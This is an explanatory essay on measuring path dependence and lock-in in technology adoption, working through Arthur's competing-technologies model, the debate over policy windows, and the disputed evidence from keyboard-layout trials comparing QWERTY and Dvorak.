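# Can path dependence in technology adoption be measured well enough to support closing-window arguments?

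## What a closing-window argument claims

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain why a keyboard layout or a railway gauge can stay in use long after the circumstances that favoured it have gone. Their work started a dispute, still unsettled, about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology.

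It also gave a respectable vocabulary to the closing-window argument, which people make about almost every new technology. The argument is that people should decide soon, because the choice is easy to make or change today and will later be difficult or impossible to change. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is a recent example, about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. The window is a reversibility window, the period in which people would gain more than they lose by undoing a choice.

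### Four claims in one

Anyone who makes the argument in full commits to four claims:

1. The choice is open now.
2. The cost of changing it rises with time.
3. By some date that cost will pass the benefit of changing.
4. Waiting will not teach enough to make up for what the delay loses.

Evidence can refute any one of these claims without refuting the others. The choice may not be open, either because events have already settled it or because nobody yet has real alternatives to choose between. The cost of change may fall, sometimes because of new inventions. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) gives the example of microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the rules that had governed American telecommunications and helped bring about the break-up of the telephone company AT&T.

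The claim about a crossing date, when the cost of change overtakes the benefit, is the easiest to leave out. If the cost rises for a while and then levels off below the benefit, delay makes the change more expensive but never rules it out. Growth in the number of users doesn't produce a crossing by itself. If each user would pay $50 to switch and gain $80, switching is worthwhile whether there are a thousand users or a million. The window closes only if something grows faster than the benefit, such as the equipment that accumulates around the technology or the difficulty of getting everybody to move at once.

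David's own advice to governments leans towards delay. Where choices reinforce themselves, he thinks public policy should try to stop the market from committing before enough is known, and should fund efforts to learn more. How long to wait then depends on how fast useful knowledge arrives. But when officials put off setting a technical standard, a de facto one can emerge anyway and may later turn out to be a poor one, as David pointed out in an earlier chapter, *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*. Preparation also takes time, which is why *Radical Optionality*, on AI regulation, warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear before building the capacity to govern. So "act now" can mean either picking an option or keeping others from picking one, and evidence for one may not support the other.

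### The vocabulary

David defines path dependence through probability theory. A token that moves at random around a board with one exit square will eventually reach that exit whatever its route, and David calls such a process "pre-destined". If the board has two exits, the route determines which one the token reaches. This second process is path dependent, or non-ergodic in technical language, because its long-run odds depend on its earlier moves.

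The token gets stuck on both boards, so an observer who sees only a stuck token cannot tell whether its history mattered.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a familiar real case. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces the common gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the British engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. More than half of the world's railway routes now have this gauge, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one.

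A *switching cost* is anything a user, firm or state has to spend, do or lose to move from one option to another, including money, retraining and lost compatibility. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to give their employer new account details and set up every regular payment again. A *network effect* exists when an option becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does with every friend who gets one. *Tipping* is the point after which one option's lead grows by itself until it takes most of the market. A school class may be split between two messaging apps for weeks, but once enough pupils settle on one, the rest follow, including those who preferred the other.

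*Lock-in* is a state that is very unlikely to change without an outside shock, even where a better alternative exists. An office whose files are all in one program's format will tend to stay with that program, since no employee gains by switching alone. David compares lock-in to entering a trapping region, like a ball that has rolled into a hollow and needs an outside push to get out. The term doesn't imply that the state is a bad one.

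Puffert's account of railway gauge explains why the cost of leaving a standard would rise. A durable machine ties its owner to a gauge only while it lasts, and none of the original gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century still runs. The gauge outlasted that equipment because track and wheels have to fit each other and never wear out at the same time, and because each railway wants to run trains onto its neighbours' lines. Every new line built to the common gauge added another party that would have to agree to a change.

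### When somebody should have acted

Most of the quarrel among economists is over whether any of this does harm. The leading sceptics, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, published in 1995, divided path dependence into three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, and nothing is lost. A person parts their hair on the left one day on a whim and does so for life.
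- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it. People regret the outcome, though they made no mistake given what they knew.
- **Third-degree:** the outcome is worse, and some feasible arrangement for recognising and reaching the better one exists or once existed. This is a remediable error.

They illustrate all three with home video recorders, where the VHS format beat its rival Beta. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree. If Beta would have proved better, but only in ways that nobody could see at the time, it was second-degree. It was third-degree if most early buyers preferred Beta and each failed to realise that the others did too, or if everyone today would gain from moving to Beta after paying all the costs of the move. (Liebowitz and Margolis do not believe that Beta was better.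 They use the story because so many people do.)

Only third-degree path dependence implies that someone should have acted. That criticism is fair only if a better option existed and people could have known about it and reached it. In first-degree cases there was no better option, and in second-degree cases either people could not have known about it or the cost of changing institutions would have cancelled the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that if getting millions of buyers to coordinate would have cost more than it was worth, no feasible alternative existed and the market made no error.

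David rejects the whole scheme because it sorts outcomes, while path dependence is a property of processes. He also argues that the third degree is nearly empty by construction, since rational people who all know they could gain from moving, even after paying every cost, are unlikely to stay put long enough to be studied. His further objection is that the scheme takes the cost of escape as given, when better choices earlier might have avoided it. His example is the repair of old software before the year 2000. The repairs were expensive because of how programmers had once written the code, yet they entered the accounts as productive investment.

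That last objection describes the situation after a window has closed, when an arrangement that was a mistake to enter is no longer worth leaving. I doubt it divides the two sides as much as the tone suggests, because Liebowitz and Margolis explicitly count a case as third-degree path dependence if a feasible improvement was available at some time in the past, even if none exists today. A closing-window argument is a forecast of such a case, in which a better arrangement is feasible now but will not be later.

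These forecasts are weakest on the knowledge condition. Puffert observes that the historical cases cited for path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight, which makes them second-degree. An advocate who warns of harms that nobody can yet describe is predicting a second-degree outcome, and nobody can act on that prediction by choosing the right option today. But people who cannot tell which option will prove better may still know which will be harder to leave, and given what they know, it can be sensible to give up something now to keep the ability to leave.

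### Process and outcome

*The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (Vergne and Durand, 2010) sets out conditions for testing whether a case is path dependent. The process must be contingent, meaning that the starting conditions did not already fix the result. It must also be self-reinforcing, so that each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. A process that meets both conditions ends in lock-in unless an outside shock disturbs it.

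Vergne and Durand object that studies conflate path dependence as a process, in which history unfolds in a self-reinforcing way, with path dependence as an outcome, a state that persists. QWERTY's survival on keyboards, for example, is an outcome, and it does not establish how the layout won. They therefore want researchers to rely less on historical case studies and more on simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation. A case study covers only what happened, but contingency is a claim about what would have happened if history were rerun.

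Contingency, self-reinforcement and lock-in each correspond to part of the closing-window argument. Without contingency, early action is wasted because the process will reach the same outcome anyway. Self-reinforcement is a reason to expect the cost of change to rise, and lock-in occurs once that cost exceeds the benefit of changing.

Some windows close without path dependence. Reversing a decision to dam a valley is cheap before the concrete is poured and expensive afterwards, even though no network effects or tipping are involved. Such windows are probably easier to measure, since an engineer can estimate the cost of demolition.

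### Knowledge early, power late

None of these conditions concerns what people might learn by waiting. The standard treatment of that problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He described a "dilemma of control": in a technology's early years, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in their reassessment of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

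Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was clear, but change was hard. This was partly because other technologies had come to depend on the car. There is also a political difficulty, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

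The dilemma is awkward for closing-window arguments because the conditions that make early action easy also make it ill-informed. Evidence that a window is wide open therefore tends also to be evidence that nobody knows much yet. Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling stress that he proposed several ways to do this, including keeping a range of technical options available and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

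The philosopher Marvin Croy points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that flexibility costs money, so somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring or correcting it either. Collingridge's advice calls for estimating the cost of correction in the early years, when it is hardest to measure. The objection applies equally to any attempt to predict when a window will close.

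Croy argues that ignorance comes in degrees and that most technologies fall between the two horns of the dilemma, so he does not conclude that measurement is hopeless. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. That seems right to me, and it suggests that window estimates will be most reliable for technologies that resemble older ones.

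### Lock-in by degrees

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could make institutions last for millions of years. It defines lock-in by a change in uncertainty, whereas definitions of lock-in as a trap invite a yes-or-no answer. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that time and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations.

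They chose this over the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". In effect, they object that what is impossible depends on who is trying to make the change. Ord's definition therefore requires a list of who has which options, and they think that list is often hard to draw up.

Uncertainty can fall by any amount, so lock-in becomes a matter of degree. If two rival standards are equally likely to prevail in the long run, the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. At odds of 70 to 30 it is about 0.88 bits, and at 99 to 1 about 0.08. There is no specific moment of lock-in unless somebody picks a threshold. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the stability of institutions could grow in the same gradual way. A ruling group might first secure its position for a few decades, then invest in extending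 that to a few centuries, with no sharp date at which its values became fixed.

They admit that the definition does not distinguish a society that rashly locked in its first guess from one that thought for a long time and is now unlikely to change its mind. It also leaves out the cost of changing the outcome. Uncertainty about an outcome can collapse because people like what they have, even if changing it would still be cheap. A fall in uncertainty is therefore evidence about a window, but it does not show when the window closes.

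### What a measurement has to deliver

To support a closing-window argument with numbers, a researcher needs three things.

- **The cost of reversal as a function of time, *C*(*t*).** A single figure for today is not enough, because the argument depends on the slope. The figure also has to cover everybody who would need to move and the expense of coordinating them, which is more than one user's switching cost.
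- **The benefit of reversal, *B*(*t*).** This means comparing the present path with one that nobody took. David regards such counterfactuals as the hard part of the subject, harder than testing whether a process is path dependent at all.
- **An error range for the date *t\** at which *C* passes *B*.** A best guess with no range around it cannot tell anyone whether they have two years or twenty.

Some invented figures show how errors in the first two carry over to the third. If reversing a choice would cost $40 million today, the cost rises by $10 million a year, and the benefit of reversal stays at $100 million, the window closes in six years. If the benefit could be anywhere from $70 million to $130 million, the window closes in three to nine years. If the cost rises by only $5 million a year, the central estimate becomes twelve years and the range becomes six to eighteen. A slowly closing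 window is therefore harder to date than a fast one, even with equally good data. And if the data are also consistent with a cost that levels off at $90 million, the range has no upper end, because the window may never close.

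## How economic models produce a window

Nobody can observe the cost of a future reversal, so any estimate of *C*(*t*) depends on a theory of why that cost rises. Most economists use a theory from W. Brian Arthur, who built a small mathematical model of competing technologies in the early 1980s. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), has more than 13,000 citations, according to the complexity researcher Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

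An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with a story in which cars arrive on an island at about the same time and the drivers have no preference for either side of the road. They use both sides until one happens to get far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and then everyone else adopts it. The winning side need not be the better one. Paying a few drivers to switch sides would not change the outcome and would cause accidents.

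### Two kinds of adopter

In the model, people use an outdated machine until it breaks and must then choose between two new technologies, A and B. They choose one at a time, and each choice is permanent. Each newcomer is equally likely to be an A-fan, who would pick A if nobody had adopted anything yet, or a B-fan. Every adoption makes that technology more attractive to later adopters, for instance because engineers learn from its use and improve it.

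Write *x* for the number of people who have adopted A so far and *y* for the number who have adopted B. The payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-fan | *a* + *rx* | *b* + *ry* |
| B-fan | *c* + *sx* | *e* + *sy* |

Here *a* is larger than *b*, and *e* is larger than *c*. Each earlier adoption is worth *r* to an A-fan and *s* to a B-fan.

A B-fan chooses A when A's payoff is higher, which happens when *c* + *sx* > *e* + *sy*, or equivalently when *x* − *y* > (*e* − *c*)/*s*. That is, A's lead must exceed the B-fan's preference for B divided by the value of one adoption. Similarly, A-fans choose B once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

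Between those two thresholds, everybody follows their own taste. A's lead goes up by one when an A-fan arrives and down by one when a B-fan arrives. To an observer who knows every payoff but not the order of arrival, A's lead is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. Past either threshold, everyone picks the leader, so the leader's advantage keeps growing and the walk can never come back. Probability theorists call such thresholds absorbing barriers.

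The walk eventually hits one of the barriers with probability one. A forecaster can therefore be certain that one technology will take the whole market without knowing which. The odds depend on the distance to each barrier. If A-fans would tolerate a deficit of 30 before switching and B-fans a deficit of only 10, A wins about three times in four. The "historical small events" of Arthur's title are the things the observer doesn't know, in this case the order in which people's old machines break down.

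All of this depends on payoffs that rise with adoption. For some technologies they fall instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because the good dam sites run out. In such cases, people who prefer the leading technology start choosing the one that is behind. The barriers then push the lead back towards zero and the market settles at an even split, so there is no window. Arthur thinks governments can usually let the best mix emerge by itself under these conditions.

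### How long it stays open

Suppose that each fan values their favourite technology at $100 more than the alternative, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds $10 to its value. B-fans then switch to A once A leads by more than 10 adoptions. Leads are whole numbers, so lock-in happens at a lead of 11. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains this rule.

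Let *D*(*x*) now stand for the average number of adoptions still to come before lock-in when the lead is *x*. One adoption takes place, and the lead then moves up or down with equal odds:

*D*(*x*) = 1 + ½*D*(*x* + 1) + ½*D*(*x* − 1)

At leads of 11 and −11 the window has already closed, so *D* is zero there. The solution is *D*(*x*) = 11² − *x*². If neither technology starts with a lead, the window stays open for 121 adoptions on average.

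If each adoption is worth $5 instead of $10, B-fans abandon B when the lead passes 20, lock-in comes at 21, and the average window is 441 adoptions. Doubling the threshold nearly quadruples the average window.

Ordinary measurement error makes the window hard to estimate. If a researcher knows both the $100 and the $10 only to within 20 per cent, the threshold could be anywhere from 6.7 to 15, and the average window anywhere from 49 to 256 adoptions. Even with perfect inputs, the length of the window would be uncertain because adopters arrive in random order. With a barrier at exactly 11, about one market in ten locks in within 30 or so adoptions, and about one in ten is still open after 250.

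The average window grows with roughly the square of the threshold only when the two technologies have equal numbers of fans. If 55 per cent of newcomers are A-fans, the walk drifts towards A, and doubling the threshold only a little more than doubles the average window, from about 88 adoptions with barriers at 11 to about 204 with barriers at 21. A wins about 90 per cent of the time with barriers at 11 and more than 98 per cent with barriers at 21. Windows are longest, and hardest to put a date on, when the rivals have equal numbers of fans. If the better technology is simply the one with more fans, the choice matters least in those contests.

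The model's clock counts adoptions, too. Turning 121 adoptions into a date takes a separate forecast of how quickly adopters will arrive.

### The price of reopening it

Once A has locked in, the subsidy needed to win back a B-fan equals what they gain by choosing A, which is *sd* − (*e* − *c*) at a lead of *d*. In the dollar example, this is $10 at a lead of 11 and $400 at a lead of 50. A-fans still choose A, so this subsidy only makes the next adopter equally likely to choose A or B again. To ensure that the next adopter chooses B whichever type they are, the authority must offer (*a* − *b*) + *rd*, which is $210 at a lead of 11 and $600 at a lead of 50.

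Each subsidised adoption cuts the lead by one, so the next costs $10 less. If the lead is 11 when the subsidies start, the authority has to pay for 22 adoptions, about $2,300 in total, before B holds the market unaided. If the lead is 50, it has to pay for 61 adoptions, about $18,300 in total. The subsidy per adopter rises linearly with the lead, and the total rises much faster.

Arthur concluded that after lock-in, small subsidies have no effect and large ones can overshoot. In his example, a government wants a balance of road and rail freight and subsidises whichever has fallen behind. Any subsidy large enough to have an effect swings the market and drives out the previously dominant mode.

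The subsidy needed to win over an A-fan rises only slightly at the barrier, however, from $200 at a lead of 10 to $210 at a lead of 11. At 11, the market loses its chance of reversing without help. The reversibility window closes when the cost of bringing B back exceeds the benefit, which can happen at a different time. If bringing B back were worth $18,300, the window would stay open for 39 adoptions after lock-in. If it were worth $1,000, the window would have closed before lock-in. People who make closing-window arguments often treat lock-in and the end of the reversibility window as the same date.

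The model also understates the losses in many real networks because it assumes that people who already own A keep their payoff whatever later adopters do. Owners of a telephone or fax machine would lose contacts if other people switched to an incompatible technology.

### The narrow window

In a 1987 chapter on technical standards, Paul David warned of a "narrow policy window", a brief period in which a public authority can steer the choice of a standard effectively and at moderate cost. He also described a "blind giant's quandary", in which the authority has the most influence over the choice when it knows least about which standard will serve people best. This is Collingridge's dilemma of control applied to a choice between rival standards.

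David's earlier chapter on technology diffusion describes the drawbacks of both setting a standard early and waiting. Potential users of a network tend to hold back in the hope that others will bear the cost of becoming compatible with them, so an official standard can speed adoption. But officials would have to choose it before anyone knows what the rival systems can do or which features users will value most. A premature standard would also remove the incentive to keep developing the alternatives. David presents this as a trade-off between fairly certain benefits from wider use now and a chance of better technology later.

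Suppose that, in Arthur's random walk model, a regulator knows that 55 per cent of adopters are fans of one technology, but not which one, and can learn only by watching what people choose. The only useful evidence is then one technology's lead over the other. The same lead determines how close the market is to lock-in, so the regulator becomes more confident only as the window closes. When one technology is 5 adoptions ahead, the chance that it has more fans is 73 per cent. At 10 ahead, the last step before lock-in, it is 88 per cent. If the two are level after 200 adoptions, the regulator knows no more about which has more fans than on the first day.

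Real regulators have other sources of information, such as engineering tests and user trials, which can give them more time between learning which technology is better and the window closing. This is one reason David favours public spending on information over picking a winner.

### Backing the leader or the laggard

Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* adds a public authority to Arthur's model. The better of the two standards is the one that more than half of adopters prefer, but the authority doesn't know which it is. The authority can favor one standard by paying for some adoptions or by making them itself as a large buyer. Its best policy depends on its patience, meaning how much weight it gives to later adopters.

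An authority that cares only about today's users should immediately support the leading standard if its lead is large enough, because an extra member is worth more to existing users in the bigger network. Whether that network has the better technology matters mainly to future users.

A very patient authority should support the trailing standard until the lead is halved. If A is 10 adoptions ahead, the authority should steer the next five to B. Cabral and Kretschmer explain this as a compromise. A's lead is some evidence that A is better, so cancelling it would discard that evidence, while leaving it alone would risk an early commitment to the wrong standard. If A is better, it will most likely still win. In the even contest above, cutting the lead from 10 to 5 raises the expected remaining life of the window from 21 adoptions to 96.

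Cabral and Kretschmer also ask when an authority that can act only once should do so. A very patient one should wait until the last moment before lock-in, since every adoption up to then adds information and it loses nothing by waiting. This advice is risky when the lock-in threshold is only an estimate. An authority that puts the threshold at 20 when it is really 10 will still be waiting after lock-in, and it will learn nothing more, because everyone then chooses the leader whatever their tastes. For moderately patient authorities, they think the best course may be to support neither side.

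Cabral and Kretschmer's main illustration is the second generation of mobile phones. The European Commission mandated a standard very early, while the American regulator let the market decide. Europeans took up mobile phones faster at first and could use them in more places, though the difference later disappeared. The competing standards of the next generation were both based on CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the American market. Cabral and Kretschmer conclude that either one of the two authorities was wrong or the two gave different weight to the interests of early users.

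Governments can also give one technology an advantage through their ordinary purchases. In the mid-1970s the US Air Force ordered about sixty cargo and tanker aircraft based on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 instead of buying from Boeing, which kept the DC-10 programme going for longer. The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for its submarines had a more lasting effect. By the time a civilian market for nuclear power appeared, light water had already crossed the barrier and the window for other designs had closed, even though light water had a reputation for being inferior to them.

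### Which assumptions do the work

In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait, nobody owns or prices the technologies, expectations about later adopters play no part, and payoffs rise without limit as adoption grows. Arthur was open about these simplifications. Relaxing them can change the length of the window or remove it.

Whether lock-in is certain depends first on the payoffs. In the example of $100 and $10, it is certain when the benefit from earlier adopters grows without limit. If that benefit stops growing at $150, which a technology reaches with its fifteenth user, the chance of lock-in falls to about 2 per cent. A B-fan will then choose A only while B has fewer than five users, because after that A's advantage from earlier adopters can never exceed $100. Lock-in must therefore happen within the first 19 adoptions or not at all. A researcher with data on only the first fifteen users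 of each technology could not tell the two cases apart.

Arthur noted that rival technologies can share a market if the gains from learning run out. *Standardization in Decentralized Economies* (Auriol and Benaim 2000) ties this outcome to how a standard's benefit changes with adoption. In its model, people care about a standard's market share, whereas Arthur's adopters care about the number of users.

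- If the benefit climbs ever more steeply with market share, as they expect for traffic rules and electrical norms, one standard always wins and it may be the worse one.
- If the benefit rises in a straight line, as for telephones and fax machines, the better standard wins.
- If it flattens out, as for video recorders and personal computers, several standards may survive, and nobody gets stuck with an inferior one.

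So the case for early official action holds for only one of these shapes. Video recorders, a favourite example of lock-in, fall into the group where Auriol and Benaim expect no lock-in, which is also a difficulty for Arthur's account.

The sceptics' main objection concerns ownership. Liebowitz and Margolis examine another of Arthur's illustrations, a table of payoffs in which all adopters have the same tastes. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. Everyone after that does the same, although each would get a higher payoff from B if more than thirty people used it. They point out that if payoffs depend on how many people have already adopted, everybody would rather go last, and nobody would start. In real markets somebody has to reward the early adopters, and whoever does so also has a reason to steer them to the better option.

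They picture A and B as two towns competing for firms. A landowner can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money later from higher rents. With 100 firms expected, the owner of town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 (in the table's units) on such inducements and the owner of town B up to 2,090, so B can outbid A. The owner of a patent or copyright can subsidize early adopters of a technology in the same way.

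Arthur's model excludes this case by assumption, because it covers only technologies open to everyone. He considered giving pioneers a right to compensation from later users, but doubted that it would work well, because latecomers can design around a right that covers one narrow design, while a right that covers a whole technology discourages others from exploring. David, answering the sceptics, adds that the people who would need to coordinate may not yet exist, or may not yet realise that their interests are connected. He also points out that the table was only a teaching device and isn't an example of path dependence, because the order in which people arrive makes no difference to it.

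Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, draws on the literature on standards to describe the problems that owners can cause. A firm that sponsors a standard may deliberately make its system incompatible with others, so that customers find it costly to leave, and may try to keep converters off the market. Rival sponsors compete by cutting prices for new customers before they commit, but this does little for people who already own the equipment. Ownership therefore doesn't guarantee that the better technology wins. But it changes the forecast, because a window can stay open well past Arthur's barrier if someone owns the losing technology and has the money to revive it.

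Economists disagree most sharply about foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people knew the whole table and expected more than thirty adopters, they would all choose B from the start. In a related result, Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, proved that firms with complete information and identical preferences never get trapped in an old standard. Firms can get trapped when information is incomplete, since each may hesitate to move without knowing whether the others will follow.

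Arthur, however, found that foresight can make lock-in worse. Suppose adopters care about how many people will eventually use each technology, and a B-fan arrives when A leads by only 4. If they look only at the present, they choose B. If they expect A to end up far ahead, they choose A now, and others who reason the same way make the expectation come true. The results are compatible because foresight helps people who want the same thing and know it, but speeds up tipping among people who want different things or are guessing about one another. In the second situation, it is hard to date a window from sales figures, because expectations may have tipped the market while the lead was still small.

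Greenstein objects that this literature defines irreversibility too strictly to match how technologies change. He asks whether some features of a standard are easier to alter than others, and whether lock-in has degrees. Arthur's adopters choose A or B as a whole, while engineers revise real standards piece by piece. A model with a single lead and two barriers cannot show which pieces will stay easy to change.

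## The evidence on the QWERTY keyboard

QWERTY is the most famous example of a market said to be stuck with an inferior technology. David (1985) introduced it to economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, which argued that competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". Researchers have since tested whether the layout won by accident and whether a better one existed. To support a closing-window argument, the case would also have to show how the cost of switching changed over time.

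### David's account

In the 1860s Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a writing machine whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, swung up to strike the paper from below. Typists could not see what they had typed, and the bars tended to jam when two rose in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine, and its mechanics moved the keys into nearly their modern order.

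The QWERTY typewriter sold badly at first, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of them. Rival makers were selling machines with no typebars to jam. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

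David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its pioneers developed it on Remington's keyboard. Touch typing made the machine and the typist's memory parts of one system, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. An office wanted the keyboard that most typists knew, and a typist wanted to learn the one that most offices had. This produced economies of scale, because each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. David compares the typists' choices to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour, so that early draws shift the odds for later ones.

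David's third mechanism is the quasi-irreversibility of investment. Retraining typists cost more than changing the keys on a machine, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David says that the cost of converting machines was falling while the cost of converting people was rising, but he gives no figures for either.

To support the claim that QWERTY was the wrong system, David relied on the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor of education in Seattle, patented in the 1930s. Dvorak designed it to reduce finger movement. Time magazine reported his finding that typists made only 32 per cent of their strokes on the home row with QWERTY, against 70 per cent with his layout. David added that, according to US Navy experiments, the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

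### The Navy's typists

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" for QWERTY's inferiority. In *Typing Errors*, an article in Reason, they recount that neither the Library of Congress nor the National Archives could produce the Navy study, and that they finally got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak supporters.

In the 1944 study, the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. They started at 32 words a minute, well below the Navy's standard of competence, and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75 per cent. The Navy also gave 18 typists further training on QWERTY, and their speed rose 28 per cent from 29 words a minute.

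The ten-day claim is close to what these numbers imply. Someone who types 75 per cent faster does six extra hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, so they would make up for 83 hours of training in about 14 days of continuous typing. This assumes that the whole gain came from the keyboard, but some of it may have had other causes.

Liebowitz and Margolis found several reasons to doubt that the keyboard caused much of the Dvorak group's greater improvement in the Navy study. The Dvorak group scored 15 points above average for dexterity, so its members were typing far below their ability and would probably have improved with any practice. The Navy's report has no such scores for the QWERTY group and does not explain how either group was chosen. The Navy also compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but used the averages of the QWERTY typists' first four and last four tests,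 because three of those typists had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half.

Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was also involved in the study. He was a lieutenant commander in the Navy during the war and its leading expert on time-and-motion studies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) cites a 1961 account according to which he both ran the study and wrote the report. His involvement alone would not invalidate the results, but it makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the unequal measurement.

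### Strong's test for the government

By 1954 the federal government was considering a move to the Dvorak keyboard. It commissioned a trial from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, and the General Services Administration published it as *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956).

Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 100 hours to regain their old QWERTY speed. Strong then added ten QWERTY typists of matching skill and gave both groups further training. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself and recommended that the government spend the money on more QWERTY practice for its existing typists.

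Dvorak's supporters thought Strong was biased too. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, quotes a letter that Strong wrote in 1949, seven years before his report. Strong wrote that he had developed material to speed up typists on the standard keyboard and meant to exploit it "in opposition to the change to new keyboards". Parkinson adds that much of the trial's data seems to have been lost or destroyed. The missing data are a more serious problem than the letter, which shows that Strong had made up his mind but does not identify a mistake in the trial. Liebowitz and Margolis could expose the Navy's averaging only because the Navy report's footnotes gave the numbers, and nobody can check Strong's work in the same way. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely sympathetic review of Liebowitz and Margolis, notes that even they do not consider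 Strong's study faultless.

Both trials were too small to detect a modest difference. If individual typists' gains had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison between two groups of ten would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to reveal a real advantage of 5 per cent.

Both trials also used people who could already type. A country can change its keyboard without retraining anybody if schools teach the new layout to beginners, so how fast beginners learn matters at least as much, and the evidence on that is worse. Dvorak and his co-authors compared seventh- and eighth-graders learning his layout at the University of Chicago's laboratory school with QWERTY students in ordinary high schools, who took different tests and had classes of different lengths. Even in that comparison, the Dvorak students' advantage seemed to shrink as training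 went on. Parkinson mentions a programme in Tacoma, Washington, where 2,700 students reportedly learned Dvorak in a third of the usual time, but he describes no comparison group. Parkinson wanted a new test lasting at least a year, with two classes of beginners and two of experienced typists, half on each keyboard.

### How large the gain might be

The results of later trials were much closer to Strong's than to the Navy's. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached 97.6 per cent of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither study had a control group that got the same extra practice on QWERTY. Including one would probably have made Dvorak look worse.

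Other researchers have estimated the difference from hand and finger movements. Kay's earlier paper, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), lists three such estimates, cited by Liebowitz and Margolis, that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent.

These figures allow a rough calculation, which neither side made, of how long a typist would take to recover the time spent retraining. A hundred hours is 5 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster, someone who types all day recovers a hundred hours of retraining in one year. At 6.2 per cent it takes about ten months, and at 2.3 per cent a little over two years. For someone who types for a quarter of the day, these periods are four times as long. The evidence therefore allows anything from two weeks to several years, and if Strong was right, typists would never recover the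 time. The case for changing keyboards in 1956 could have been overwhelming or non-existent.

More recent data suggest that the gain has become smaller for most people. Galbraith and Kay draw on a 2018 study of 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, which sorted them into eight types. The largest group was slow, careful typists, for whom a few per cent of speed hardly matters. Few people use all ten fingers, even among trained typists, and some self-taught typists are almost as fast as trained ones.

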